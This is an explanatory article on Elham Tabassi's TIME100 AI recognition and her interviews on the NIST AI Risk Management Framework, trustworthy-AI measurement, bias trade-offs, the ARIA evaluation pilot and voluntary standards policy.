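# Elham Tabassi's TIME100 AI recognition and public interviews on AI governance

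## Who is Elham Tabassi, and why did TIME put her on its 2023 AI list?

Elham Tabassi is an electrical engineer who worked for more than 25 years at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. She led the writing of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI), which NIST published in January 2023. On 7 September 2023, TIME magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. In March 2025 she moved to the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington.

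Tabassi has given many public interviews about the framework and the thinking behind it. Most date from her years at NIST, when she spoke for a government agency with a limited mandate. At Brookings she no longer speaks for the government, so readers need to know which post she held when she made a statement.

### What NIST can and cannot do

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists worked on measuring length, mass and electricity, which industry needed at the time, and its work now ranges from atomic clocks to cybersecurity. It is small for the task it has in AI. The Associated Press, which interviewed Tabassi in January 2024, put NIST's entire budget at $1.6 billion, and Tabassi said her AI team had "more than a dozen people".

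NIST is a non-regulatory agency that publishes guidance and measurements but cannot make binding rules or punish anyone who ignores its advice. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her written testimony to two House subcommittees in October 2023, Tabassi described how the agency works within that limit by drafting in the open with companies, universities and non-profit groups. She argued that people trust and use the results because of this open process.

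Much of what she says in interviews depends on the difference between a regulation, a standard and guidance. A regulation has legal force, so a government can fine a firm that sells dangerous electrical sockets. A standard is an agreed technical specification, such as the spacing of a socket's holes, and firms may ignore it unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Guidance is advice on how to do a task, such as planning a house's wiring.

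The AI RMF is guidance. Despite its name, NIST does not usually write formal standards itself. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write them, with industry in the lead, and NIST supplies technical evidence and expertise. Companies also cannot get a NIST certificate for their AI systems, because the agency does no certification, as Tabassi told an audience in May 2024 in Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024).

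### From fingerprints to AI policy

Tabassi joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist, according to her Brookings staff biography, *Elham Tabassi*. She worked on machine learning and computer vision, mostly for biometrics, the identification of people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits. Her best-known technical work is NIST Fingerprint Image Quality, a method for scoring the quality of fingerprint images. With an immediate score, an operator can retake a smudged print while the person is still there. TIME, in the profile that accompanied its list, called Tabassi the principal architect of the method and reported that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have deployed it. The method is now an international standard.

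Tabassi moved into AI policy in 2018 and 2019, when NIST was building a programme on trustworthy and responsible AI. Many companies and public bodies had by then issued ethical principles, but a principle such as "AI should be fair" is too vague for an engineer to build or test. Tabassi told TIME that NIST ran a competitive process for the programme and that her proposal was "to go from principles to practice". She wanted to break such principles into components that developers and users could act on and eventually measure.

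Congress then ordered NIST to produce a voluntary risk management framework for AI. The order was in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. TIME's profile presents these events as one story, in which Tabassi made her proposal, her team began research on AI security and bias, and the mandate followed. That sequence is correct, and the early research probably made NIST an obvious choice for the job. But TIME cites no legislators who say her proposal influenced them, so her influence on the Act is an inference.

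Drafting took about 18 months. NIST published a request for information, a concept paper in December 2021 and a first full draft in March 2022, and it held workshops. Tabassi told AP that more than 240 organisations took part and that NIST received about 660 sets of public comments. The team also held listening sessions with students at community colleges and minority-serving institutions. Tabassi later recalled that civil society groups pressed for audits and strict transparency, while technology developers wanted to protect their intellectual property. NIST listened to both and kept the final say over the text.

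Tabassi was chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory during the drafting, then the laboratory's associate director for emerging technologies, and by January 2024 NIST's chief AI advisor. In 2024 she was also chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the government set up at NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. On 30 January 2025, Brookings (2025) announced her appointment as director of its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and senior fellow in its Global Economy and Development programme, and she started on 10 March.

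### The framework in outline

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023 for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. One part describes the traits of a trustworthy AI system, and another sets out how organisations can manage risk.

NIST describes a trustworthy system as having seven characteristics. It does its intended job dependably, it is safe, and it withstands attacks and unexpected events. People can get information about it and know who answers for its results, and they can learn how it works and what its outputs mean. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, because its makers and users keep harmful bias in check. These characteristics are harder to measure than to describe, and Tabassi has often called measurement the largest gap in the field.

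The practical part contains 72 recommendations, which NIST sorted into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

- Govern: the employer settles who answers for the software, which internal policies apply to it and who can order staff to stop using it.
- Map: staff work out how they will use the software, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. It might, for instance, rank older applicants lower.
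- Measure: they test for the problems they have identified, perhaps by comparing the scores of equally qualified applicants of different ages.
- Manage: with the results in hand, they decide whether to correct the software, restrict its use or give it up.

Govern applies throughout the other three. "Every risk management starts with governance and ends with governance," Tabassi told TIME. The framework contains no threshold at which the employer in this example would have to stop using the software. That decision depends on the employer's risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept, which NIST left each organisation to choose.

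The framework defines risk more broadly than people usually do, combining the probability of an event with its consequences, good or bad. Tabassi said in her Washington AI Network interview that an assessment should therefore include the risk of *not* using AI. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic tool because it sometimes errs should also count the illnesses its doctors will miss without it. The definition suits an agency whose mission is to promote American innovation. It also gives an organisation that wants to go ahead with a doubtful system benefits to weigh against the possible harms.

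NIST planned to revise the framework every three to five years and to update its companion Playbook, which suggests actions for each recommendation, every six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Tabassi's team was finishing the framework. Outside experts whom NIST later consulted said that the framework still applied but that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, brought its own risks. In June 2023 NIST therefore opened a public working group to write a profile, a version of the AI RMF adapted to one technology, sector or use. By October about 1,000 people had joined.

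### How TIME chose its hundred

TIME published the TIME100 AI, its first list of influential people in AI, in September 2023, at the end of a summer in which AI had become a political subject. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, editor in chief Jacobs (2023) wrote that editors and reporters spent months gathering recommendations from dozens of sources, then narrowed hundreds of nominations to 100. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, said they wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were working on ethical questions, and innovators who applied AI to social problems.

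TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) sorts its names under four headings: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The Leaders are nearly all company executives, founders and investors, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Innovators include artists and writers as well as start-up founders. The first Shapers listed are Alondra Nelson, a policy adviser; Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce; and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's minister of digital affairs. Tabassi, a civil servant who wrote policy guidance, belongs with the Shapers.

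TIME's profile credits her with proposing a move from principles to practical policy and with leading the AI RMF from Congress's mandate to publication. NIST (2023) gave the same reasons in its notice of the award. The choice made sense at the time because the United States had no general law on AI in the private sector, as TIME's interviewer pointed out to her, and the AI RMF was the nearest thing to a common federal reference on AI risk.

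Her place on the list is good evidence that well-informed journalists, and the people they consulted, thought in the summer of 2023 that her work mattered. It is much weaker evidence that her work had changed how anyone built or used AI. Jacobs describes no scoring system and no check on the effects of a person's work, and the framework was only seven months old. Tabassi acknowledged in the profile, "It's very difficult to measure how a voluntary tool is being used."

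TIME's listing credits one person for collective work. Congress ordered the framework, hundreds of organisations commented on it and a team at NIST wrote it. Tabassi led the project, so she has a strong claim to be the person named, but the listing doesn't show what she contributed beyond what her office would have produced under someone else.

Commercial interest is a fair worry about some of the other entries. TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, and Marc Benioff runs the software company Salesforce, whose head of AI, Clara Shih, appears among the Leaders. Jacobs acknowledged the investments and wrote that TIME had disclosed them where relevant. Nothing suggests that the investments influenced the choice of Tabassi, a government scientist. NIST and Brookings have both cited the TIME listing when presenting her to the public, but these citations are not independent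 assessments of her influence.

### The interviews and how far to trust their wording

Before the framework existed, Tabassi described NIST's plans for it in a 48-minute conversation on the podcast *In AI We Trust?* (NIST, 2021). She returned with her colleague Reva Schwartz just after the framework was published, in an episode dated 6 February 2023 (Play Podcasts, *In AI We Trust?*). That April she appeared on the law firm Wiley's podcast, in the episode *AI Risk Management* (2023). In 2024 she spoke on *The Road to Accountable AI*, in Practical AI's *The path towards trustworthy AI* (2024), and at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counter-terrorism programmes.

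At Brookings, she has addressed a wider range of topics. She discussed an international summit in Brookings' *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). She also opened an event on gaps in AI data, and Brookings (2026) published a transcript. She addressed religious teaching on technology in Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026) and the dispute over catastrophic risk and regulation in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

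| Date | Venue | Her post at the time | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | *In AI We Trust?* | Chief of staff, NIST Information Technology Laboratory | Audio and short summary |
| 6 April 2023 | Wiley Connected | Chief of staff, NIST Information Technology Laboratory | Audio and timed outline |
| 7 September 2023 | TIME | Associate director for emerging technologies, NIST Information Technology Laboratory | Edited interview |
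| October 2023 | House subcommittees | Associate director, as above | Full written testimony |
| January 2024 | Associated Press | Chief AI advisor, NIST | Edited interview |
| April 2024 | *The Road to Accountable AI* | Chief AI advisor, NIST; chief technology officer, AI Safety Institute | Full machine transcript, with errors |
| 7 May 2024 | Washington AI Network | Chief AI advisor, NIST; chief technology officer, AI Safety Institute | Full machine transcript, with errors |
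| July 2024 | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Chief AI advisor, NIST | Public forum |
| 29 October 2024 | Practical AI | Chief AI advisor, NIST | Audio and chapter list |
| 17 February 2026 | TechTank, Brookings | Director, AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, Brookings | Full transcript |
| April 2026 | Brookings event on AI data | Director, as above | Full transcript, open to correction |
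| 4 June 2026 | The Brookings Current | Director, as above | Full transcript |
| September 2026 | Brookings discussion on AI and China | Director, as above | Full transcript |

TIME condensed Tabassi's answers and AP cut its interview for length, so the editors may have removed some of her qualifications. TIME also left in an error, since its text has Tabassi saying that ChatGPT was released after the AI RMF, when it was released two months before. The machine transcripts preserve whole answers but contain misheard words. The Washington AI Network text has "Dolly" for the image generator DALL-E, and "you AI" where she clearly means the EU. Her written testimony is the safest source for NIST's official position in 2023. The long podcast conversations are better for her own reasoning, as long as no conclusion depends on a single word.

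## What does she mean by trustworthy AI, and how would it be measured?

Tabassi told AP that people who work on AI often talk past each other because the same term can mean different things to different people. She had already seen this problem in computer vision. She proposes first agreeing on what the terms mean, then finding ways to measure what they describe, and then using the measurements to improve the systems. "If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it," she said in the *AI Risk Management* episode of the Wiley podcast.

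Tabassi cites NIST's face recognition tests as evidence that measurement brings improvement. In her Washington AI Network interview, she said the algorithms in the first rounds failed when a person was not looking directly into the camera. She said NIST measured the failure, developers worked on it, and the problem is now solved. Face recognition is an easy case for her argument because testers know whether two photographs show the same person. They have no such correct answers for "fair" or "safe", so measuring those depends much more on how they are defined.

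### The seven characteristics

Tabassi's team drew its list from earlier statements of principle, including the OECD's recommendation on AI and the European Union's draft AI Act. She said on the Wiley podcast that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found about 120 candidate traits in the academic literature and mapped them onto NIST's seven. The meanings below follow NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The questions are examples for a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications.

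| Characteristic | What NIST means | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the needs of its intended use, and it keeps working under the expected conditions | Do approved applicants repay as often as the software predicts? |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could its errors cost people their homes? |
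| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully | Could a fraudster tamper with the training data? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Do applicants know that software assessed them? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its outputs mean | Can the bank give a reason for a refusal? |
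| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data | Does it use data that applicants never agreed to share? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users address discrimination and harmful bias | Does it refuse reliable payers from one group more often? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, since a system that does not work cannot be trusted. A system can have some of these characteristics and lack others. For example, it may be secure but unfair. The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are scarce, and a very accurate model may be hard to interpret. NIST acknowledges that an analysis can reveal such a conflict without showing how to resolve it. An organisation can therefore use the seven characteristics to decide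 what to examine, but they do not add up to a score. NIST is now revising the framework, so the definitions may change.

### Transparent, explainable and interpretable

Tabassi insists that transparency, explainability and interpretability differ, though many documents use them as synonyms. In NIST's shorthand, transparency is about what happened in a system, explainability is about how it made a decision, and interpretability is about why it made that decision and what the result means to the user.

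One of Tabassi's examples is a refused loan. A transparent bank would document the system and the decisions staff made while building and running it. If the model is explainable, engineers can describe its internal mechanism, including its parameters, layers and weights. Neither would be much help to the applicant, who needs an interpretable result, such as a statement that their debts were too large for their income.

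Tabassi's other example is software that examines a brain scan and reports a tumour. The patient, the technician and the physician all need to know why, but each needs a different level of detail. Explaining the output also gets harder as models grow more complex. She said logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each input a fixed weight, is inherently interpretable. Deep neural networks are not, and generative AI is even harder to interpret.

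The distinction between interpretability and explainability is useful but hard to maintain in speech. When Tabassi argued for interpretability in the brain-scan case, she asked for a description of how the algorithm produced its output, which NIST defines as explainability.

### Why risk can be positive and never zero

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Suppose one software flaw in a hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one death in a year, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths. Multiplying probability by consequence gives 0.001 expected deaths a year for each flaw. NIST does not prescribe multiplication, and the hospital could reasonably worry more about the second flaw.

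Tabassi says that risk can be positive, negative or neutral, because the definition counts good consequences too. She admits this sounds strange. When an audience member asked for examples in May 2024, she gave broader access to resources, which most people would call a benefit, as a positive risk and AI that worsens social inequities as a negative one. NIST adapted this usage from an ISO standard on risk management.

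Combining gains and harms into a single total would hide the fact that they often fall on different people. A bank saves money when software processes applications quickly, but the harm of a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. NIST does warn that the people harmed are not always the system's users.

Tabassi also says that zero risk does not exist, so organisations should understand and respond to their risks without expecting to remove them all. NIST reasons that some failures are unavoidable, and that an organisation trying to prevent every one wastes resources it needs for the serious ones. It still advises organisations to stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the danger, but it gives no numerical threshold for stopping.

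### One algorithm, two uses

Face recognition is Tabassi's favourite example of how risk depends on use. She told AP that unlocking her own phone and helping police solve a crime have different requirements for security, privacy and accuracy. She gave no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons.

A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. A stranger who tries once gets in with a probability of 1 in 100,000, or 0.00001. The police compare one photograph from a crime scene with every photograph in a database. If the database holds 10 million, the expected number of false matches is:

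10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100

If the culprit is in the database and the algorithm finds him, he is one of about 101 matches, and a match picked at random has roughly a 1% chance of being him. If he is not in the database, all 100 or so matches are innocent people.

The police can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance. At one false match per 100 million comparisons, the same search would produce an average of 0.1 false matches, but the algorithm would also miss more of the people the police are looking for. A false match on a phone exposes one person's messages and photographs, while a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. Both parts of NIST's definition of risk differ between the two uses although the algorithm is the same, so Tabassi is right that its error rate alone cannot show whether it deserves trust.

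### Three kinds of bias, and Werbach's objection

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. NIST Special Publication 1270, published in March 2022, divides bias in AI into three kinds. The police search can illustrate all three.

- Computational and statistical bias comes from data and algorithms, often because a sample is unrepresentative. An algorithm that learned from few photographs of older women may confuse them more often.
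- Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. If the police have made more arrests in one district, its residents fill more of the database and receive more of the false matches.
- Human-cognitive bias comes from the way people interpret what a system tells them. A detective may trust a match because a computer produced it.

None of these requires anyone to be prejudiced. Better sampling will not remove systemic bias because, as Tabassi points out, a statistically valid survey of today's society will record its inequalities. She said on the Wiley podcast that most work on bias deals only with the computational and statistical kind, which researchers know best how to measure. She added that some bias is deliberate and harmless, such as car insurers charging different prices to drivers of different ages. NIST therefore speaks of managing *harmful* bias.

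Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, questioned how far science can settle such matters when he interviewed Tabassi for his podcast in April 2024. He said some tests of algorithmic fairness are fundamentally incompatible. In an invented example of the problem, a bank's software flags applicants as likely to default. There are two groups of 100 applicants, and in each group the software flags 80% of those who would default and 20% of those who would repay.

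| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable payers wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The software has the same error rates for both groups, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in group B. The bank could raise the share of correct flags in group B to 80% by wrongly flagging only 4 reliable payers there. But it would then refuse 5% of the reliable payers in group B and 20% of those in group A. As long as the groups default at different rates and the software flags some reliable payers, the bank cannot simultaneously equalise the share of defaulters it catches, the share of reliable payers it refuses and the share of flags that are correct.

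Tabassi replied by describing the three kinds of bias and the need to understand where each comes from. Her answer is relevant. If group A defaults more often because lenders have always charged it higher interest, the gap in default rates is a product of systemic bias, and the bank should not treat it as neutral. But she did not say which measure should win when two conflict, or who should decide. More measurement would not settle these questions, since the bank in the example already has all the numbers.

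A year earlier she had come closer to conceding the point, when she told her Wiley hosts that characteristics such as privacy, safety and bias involve human judgement, that no single number can capture them, and that ideas of fairness differ among cultures. Her three steps do not settle what a bank ought to do, because people can agree on definitions and measurements and still disagree about that.

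### Testing with real users

Tabassi calls AI socio-technical, meaning that its effects depend on the people who use it and the setting they use it in, as well as on data and algorithms. She therefore argues that laboratory tests are not enough. Engineers can learn what a system can do and some of the ways it fails by running prepared data through it outside its normal setting. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, reveals more. She told Werbach that developers also need field tests, in which the people who will use a system try it in its normal setting, and she compared these to testing medicines. She acknowledged that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible use.

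NIST has since tried to combine the three methods in a programme named Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It published NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) in May of that year, while Tabassi was its chief AI advisor, and reported the results in November 2025, after she had left. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones:

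- In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. The spoilers stood for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it had to respect users' diets and allergies. The task stood for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice. The task stood for the risk that a model states falsehoods with confidence.

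In the laboratory part, testers used fixed prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for instance by getting them to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers chatted until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators also read and judged all 508 conversations.

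NIST combined the annotators' judgements with the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The scores cover only validity and reliability, the first of the seven characteristics. NIST (2025) published three examples.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
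| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The applications did different tasks, so nobody can rank them by these scores. The differences between test methods are more informative. Applications A and B did worse with field testers than with fixed prompts, as Tabassi's argument would predict, but the meal planner did much better with field testers. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three possible reasons: users missed faults that annotators noticed, the model responded poorly to single automated prompts, or the prompts did not resemble real meal planning. If users missed the faults, field tests could be falsely reassuring. For example, a user with coeliac disease might be satisfied with a meal plan only because they did not notice that it included wheat.

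The overall score depends on how NIST combines the three results. The meal planner scored 6.30 because NIST took the highest, while an average would have given 4.16. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said that a single number is often insufficient for systems this complex.

The numbers are also uncertain. Greenberg and colleagues used only 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. They note that the meal planner's high score is based on small samples, and they have not yet calculated margins of error. In NIST's uncalibrated data, annotators recorded "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 judgements about whether a chatbot had broken a rule.

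ARIA also falls short of the field testing that Tabassi described. NIST calls the setting "pseudo-real world conditions". NIST assigned the tasks and asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but did not find out whether they cooked it or whether anyone fell ill. The pilot is good evidence that test methods can give conflicting results for the same system, but it cannot show which method best predicts harm.

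### Is measurement still the biggest gap?

In her interview with Werbach, Tabassi named measurement as the field's biggest gap, joking that she might be biased because she came from a measurement agency. She said everybody wants safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but the metrics and methods for measuring it did not exist.

Researchers have since become much better at measuring what AI can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR's original plot showed these horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which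 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The second half of their title says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". As models improve, METR needs longer tasks and has to know how long people take to do them, so each trial requires more of a skilled person's time.

A doubling of the time horizon is also a poor measure of how much better a model has become. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This does not overturn the finding of rapid progress.

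A time horizon also measures ability, whereas Tabassi was talking about trustworthiness. A model that can finish a long programming task may still leak private data or treat people unfairly. Many of her seven characteristics take judgement to assess. Evaluation remains weakest there, and evaluators cannot yet simply hand that work to AI. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

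Even when evaluators have good evidence, the public may not see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Tabassi's argument depends on a community of researchers being able to examine measurements and improve on them, which outsiders cannot do with results they are not allowed to read.

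## Why does she defend voluntary standards, and what does she want government to do?

Tabassi bases her case for voluntary guidance on the view that risk depends on use. A single face recognition rule for both police searches and phones would either be so strict that it burdened phone makers for little benefit or too loose to protect suspects. She told TIME in September 2023 that "there is no one-size-fits-all". She said a prescriptive measure would be very restrictive, would not solve the problems and could stifle innovation.

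She gave Werbach two more reasons in April 2024. NIST wanted organisations with few resources to be able to follow the framework, so it avoided anything that only a company with its own AI governance staff could do. It also wanted guidance flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The next month she told the Washington AI Network audience that AI was changing faster than evaluation, standards or even policy. NIST can revise its guidance whenever it learns something, but correcting a law requires Congress to pass another one.

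When NIST tests a system's accuracy or privacy, it does not judge how accurate or private the system needs to be, because that depends on how it is used. Tabassi told TIME that each organisation has to know its own appetite for risk, understand the trade-offs and come up with a solution.

Differences between uses are a good argument against one detailed rule for all AI, but a weaker one against binding rules in general, because a government can write one rule for phones and another for the police, and can exempt small firms or give them longer to comply. Letting each organisation set its own risk tolerance is also hard to defend when other people bear the harm. A shop can decide how much money to risk on a chatbot that sometimes quotes the wrong price, but when a hospital decides how many missed tumours to accept, its patients are the ones harmed.

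Tabassi had little choice about voluntary standards while she was at NIST, because Congress had ordered a voluntary framework and the agency has no power to issue any other kind. She explains NIST's approach well in her interviews from those years, but they cannot show whether she would have made parts of it compulsory if she could have.

### How risk management is supposed to help innovation

Tabassi argues that safety work helps innovation, contrary to the common view that it holds innovation back. In her Washington AI Network interview, she said NIST studies how to manage risk "to unlock innovation". She again cites face recognition, where developers improved their algorithms after NIST measured the failures. She also expects people to adopt AI more widely in fields such as health and agriculture once good tests and standards exist.

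Her model of a safe technology is the three-pin electrical plug, whose design protects people who know nothing about electricity. She wants AI whose design steers people towards correct use, makes misuse hard and lets them easily undo an honest mistake. She would prefer developers to build in these protections so that governments have less to repair afterwards through policy and regulation. She told AP that developers have to address trustworthiness as early as possible because fixing systems already in use costs too much.

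Both examples depended partly on outside pressure. Electrical codes require grounded outlets in new American buildings, so builders cannot leave them out to save money. Face recognition companies had a commercial reason to fix the failures NIST measured, because buyers could compare their results. A developer has less reason to fix a fault that harms people who never buy the product. Her claim is therefore convincing for faults that reduce a company's sales, but less so for others.

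### Who should do what

Tabassi told Werbach that US policy puts companies "in the driver's seat" on standards, with NIST in support. Legislators decide what the law should require. NIST offers test results that help them write clear laws, and measurement methods that help officials enforce those laws.

Suppose Congress wanted to limit the errors of AI that reads medical scans. NIST could measure how often such systems miss tumours, and a standards body could agree on a common test. Congress or a regulator it had empowered, not NIST, would then use those measurements to set the highest acceptable error rate.

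Tabassi is not against law. When TIME asked about the next steps for American regulation, she said the country needed "technical robustness to have laws that can be enforceable and are clear". She then offered a "personal thought", that the right safeguards would combine two kinds of regulation:

- Horizontal regulation applies to AI in every sector. An example would be a law that made all AI developers keep records of their tests.
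- Vertical regulation applies to one sector or use, such as AI in medical devices.

She thought the horizontal part would give different fields a uniform way to understand, manage and measure risk, while the vertical part would address the needs of each use and leave more room for innovation. This resembles the AI RMF, which has a common core and separate profiles. She called the vertical part "measurement-standards policy", which may not mean law. The TIME interview is good evidence that she accepts AI legislation, but she did not say which duties should bind companies, who should enforce them or what the penalties should be.

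### Laws that demand "safe" AI

In her most specific advice to legislators, she said in May 2024 that laws tend to require AI to be safe or non-discriminatory without explaining what those words mean or how to test for them. If standards don't explain this either, she said, courts have to decide what the words mean, "and that's not the way we wanted to go".

Her example was the AI Act, the European Union's new general law on AI. It requires some developers to show that their systems conform to its rules, but she pointed out in April 2024 that nobody had yet written the detailed specifications. European standards bodies received that task after the law had passed, so these developers knew they would have to show conformity before they could find out exactly how.

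The earlier fairness example, in which a lender's software could not satisfy every measure of fairness at once, shows why this matters. If a law only banned discrimination, the lender would not know which measure to use until somebody sued, and two courts might choose different measures. A standard could specify the measure in advance.

However, choosing a measure of fairness is a political decision, even when a technical committee makes it. Tabassi, who has attended standards meetings since 2005, admits they can be very boring. Companies can pay people to attend, but an applicant refused by a bank is unlikely to spend years in these meetings, though they can take the bank to court. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by choosing the measure themselves and leaving only the test method to the standards body. That would fit Tabassi's division of labour, although she did not propose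 it.

She also wants governments to work towards one set of interoperable standards, because data and technology cross borders. A company could then use the same tests in several countries, which she said would help trade as well as science.

### NIST under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, tested this division of labour. It gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines on evaluating and red-teaming AI, developing software securely and authenticating AI-generated content. NIST also had to plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad. AP's January 2024 interview with Tabassi is her most probing published interview on whether NIST could do all this.

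AP reminded her that she had called the deadline "almost impossible" the month before. She agreed but said her team was strong and had a head start, because its public working group had started work on related guidelines in June 2023. On 29 April 2024 NIST published four drafts for comment, and she said the following week that it was on track to finish on time.

Her replies about resources were less complete. AP cited a description of NIST as "notoriously underfunded and understaffed". Tabassi replied that "in quality of output and impact, we don't seem small" and that her team was growing. Asked whether the budget would grow too, she said that Congress sets it and that NIST was grateful. A civil servant could hardly lobby for money in a press interview, but she did not say whether NIST had enough. She was franker in May, when she said that the work was limited by the hours in the day and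 the number of staff, and that only the number of staff could change.

She hoped outsiders would add capacity through a consortium attached to the new AI Safety Institute. By May it had around 270 members, including the large AI companies, smaller firms, universities and civil society groups. When AP suggested that industry's involvement would cause controversy and asked what members had to agree to, Tabassi replied that NIST had published a template of the agreement. NIST later published the members' names as well. Outsiders can therefore see who takes part and on what terms, but companies that help design tests for their own products still have a conflict of interest.

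AP also raised a letter from members of the House science committee, who had learned that NIST intended to award grants through the institute. AP said this suggested a lack of transparency. Tabassi confirmed that NIST was exploring "a competitive process" to support cooperative research. She said NIST guarded its scientific independence and was always the final author of its own work. She did not explain why Congress had not heard about the plan sooner, which was the complaint.

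AP's interviewer said the order would require developers to submit models above a certain size and computing power for government red-teaming, and asked whether NIST would decide which ones. Tabassi said it would not, but did not say who would. She said NIST's job was to advance the science and standards behind such tests and to carry out some evaluations, because "we are a non-regulatory agency, neutral and objective".

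NIST nevertheless made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models both before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements were voluntary, so NIST was still not regulating the companies. But it was now testing their unreleased products, and a bad result could have commercial and political consequences.

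### Can a measurement agency stay neutral?

Critics feared that this work would damage NIST. In August 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, which argues that NIST has succeeded for over a century by keeping politics away from science, and that other countries adopt standards it has helped to build because they regard it as neutral. It argues that asking NIST to evaluate AI systems itself, and giving it an "increasingly politicized" safety institute, would draw NIST into disputes that would make other countries stop trusting it to be neutral.

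Tabassi defends voluntary standards by arguing that NIST measures without passing judgement. She said in May 2024 that it has no "preconceived answers" and follows the evidence. NIST had also tested face recognition products on the same principle for years. But someone must choose what to measure, and a president can influence that choice without changing any results.

The AI Action Plan, which the Trump White House published on 23 July 2025, is a clear example. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised and that the plan requires NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its other tasks under the plan, including national security evaluations, standards for secure data centres, and research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party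 talking points. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes a related demand that AI sold to the government reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

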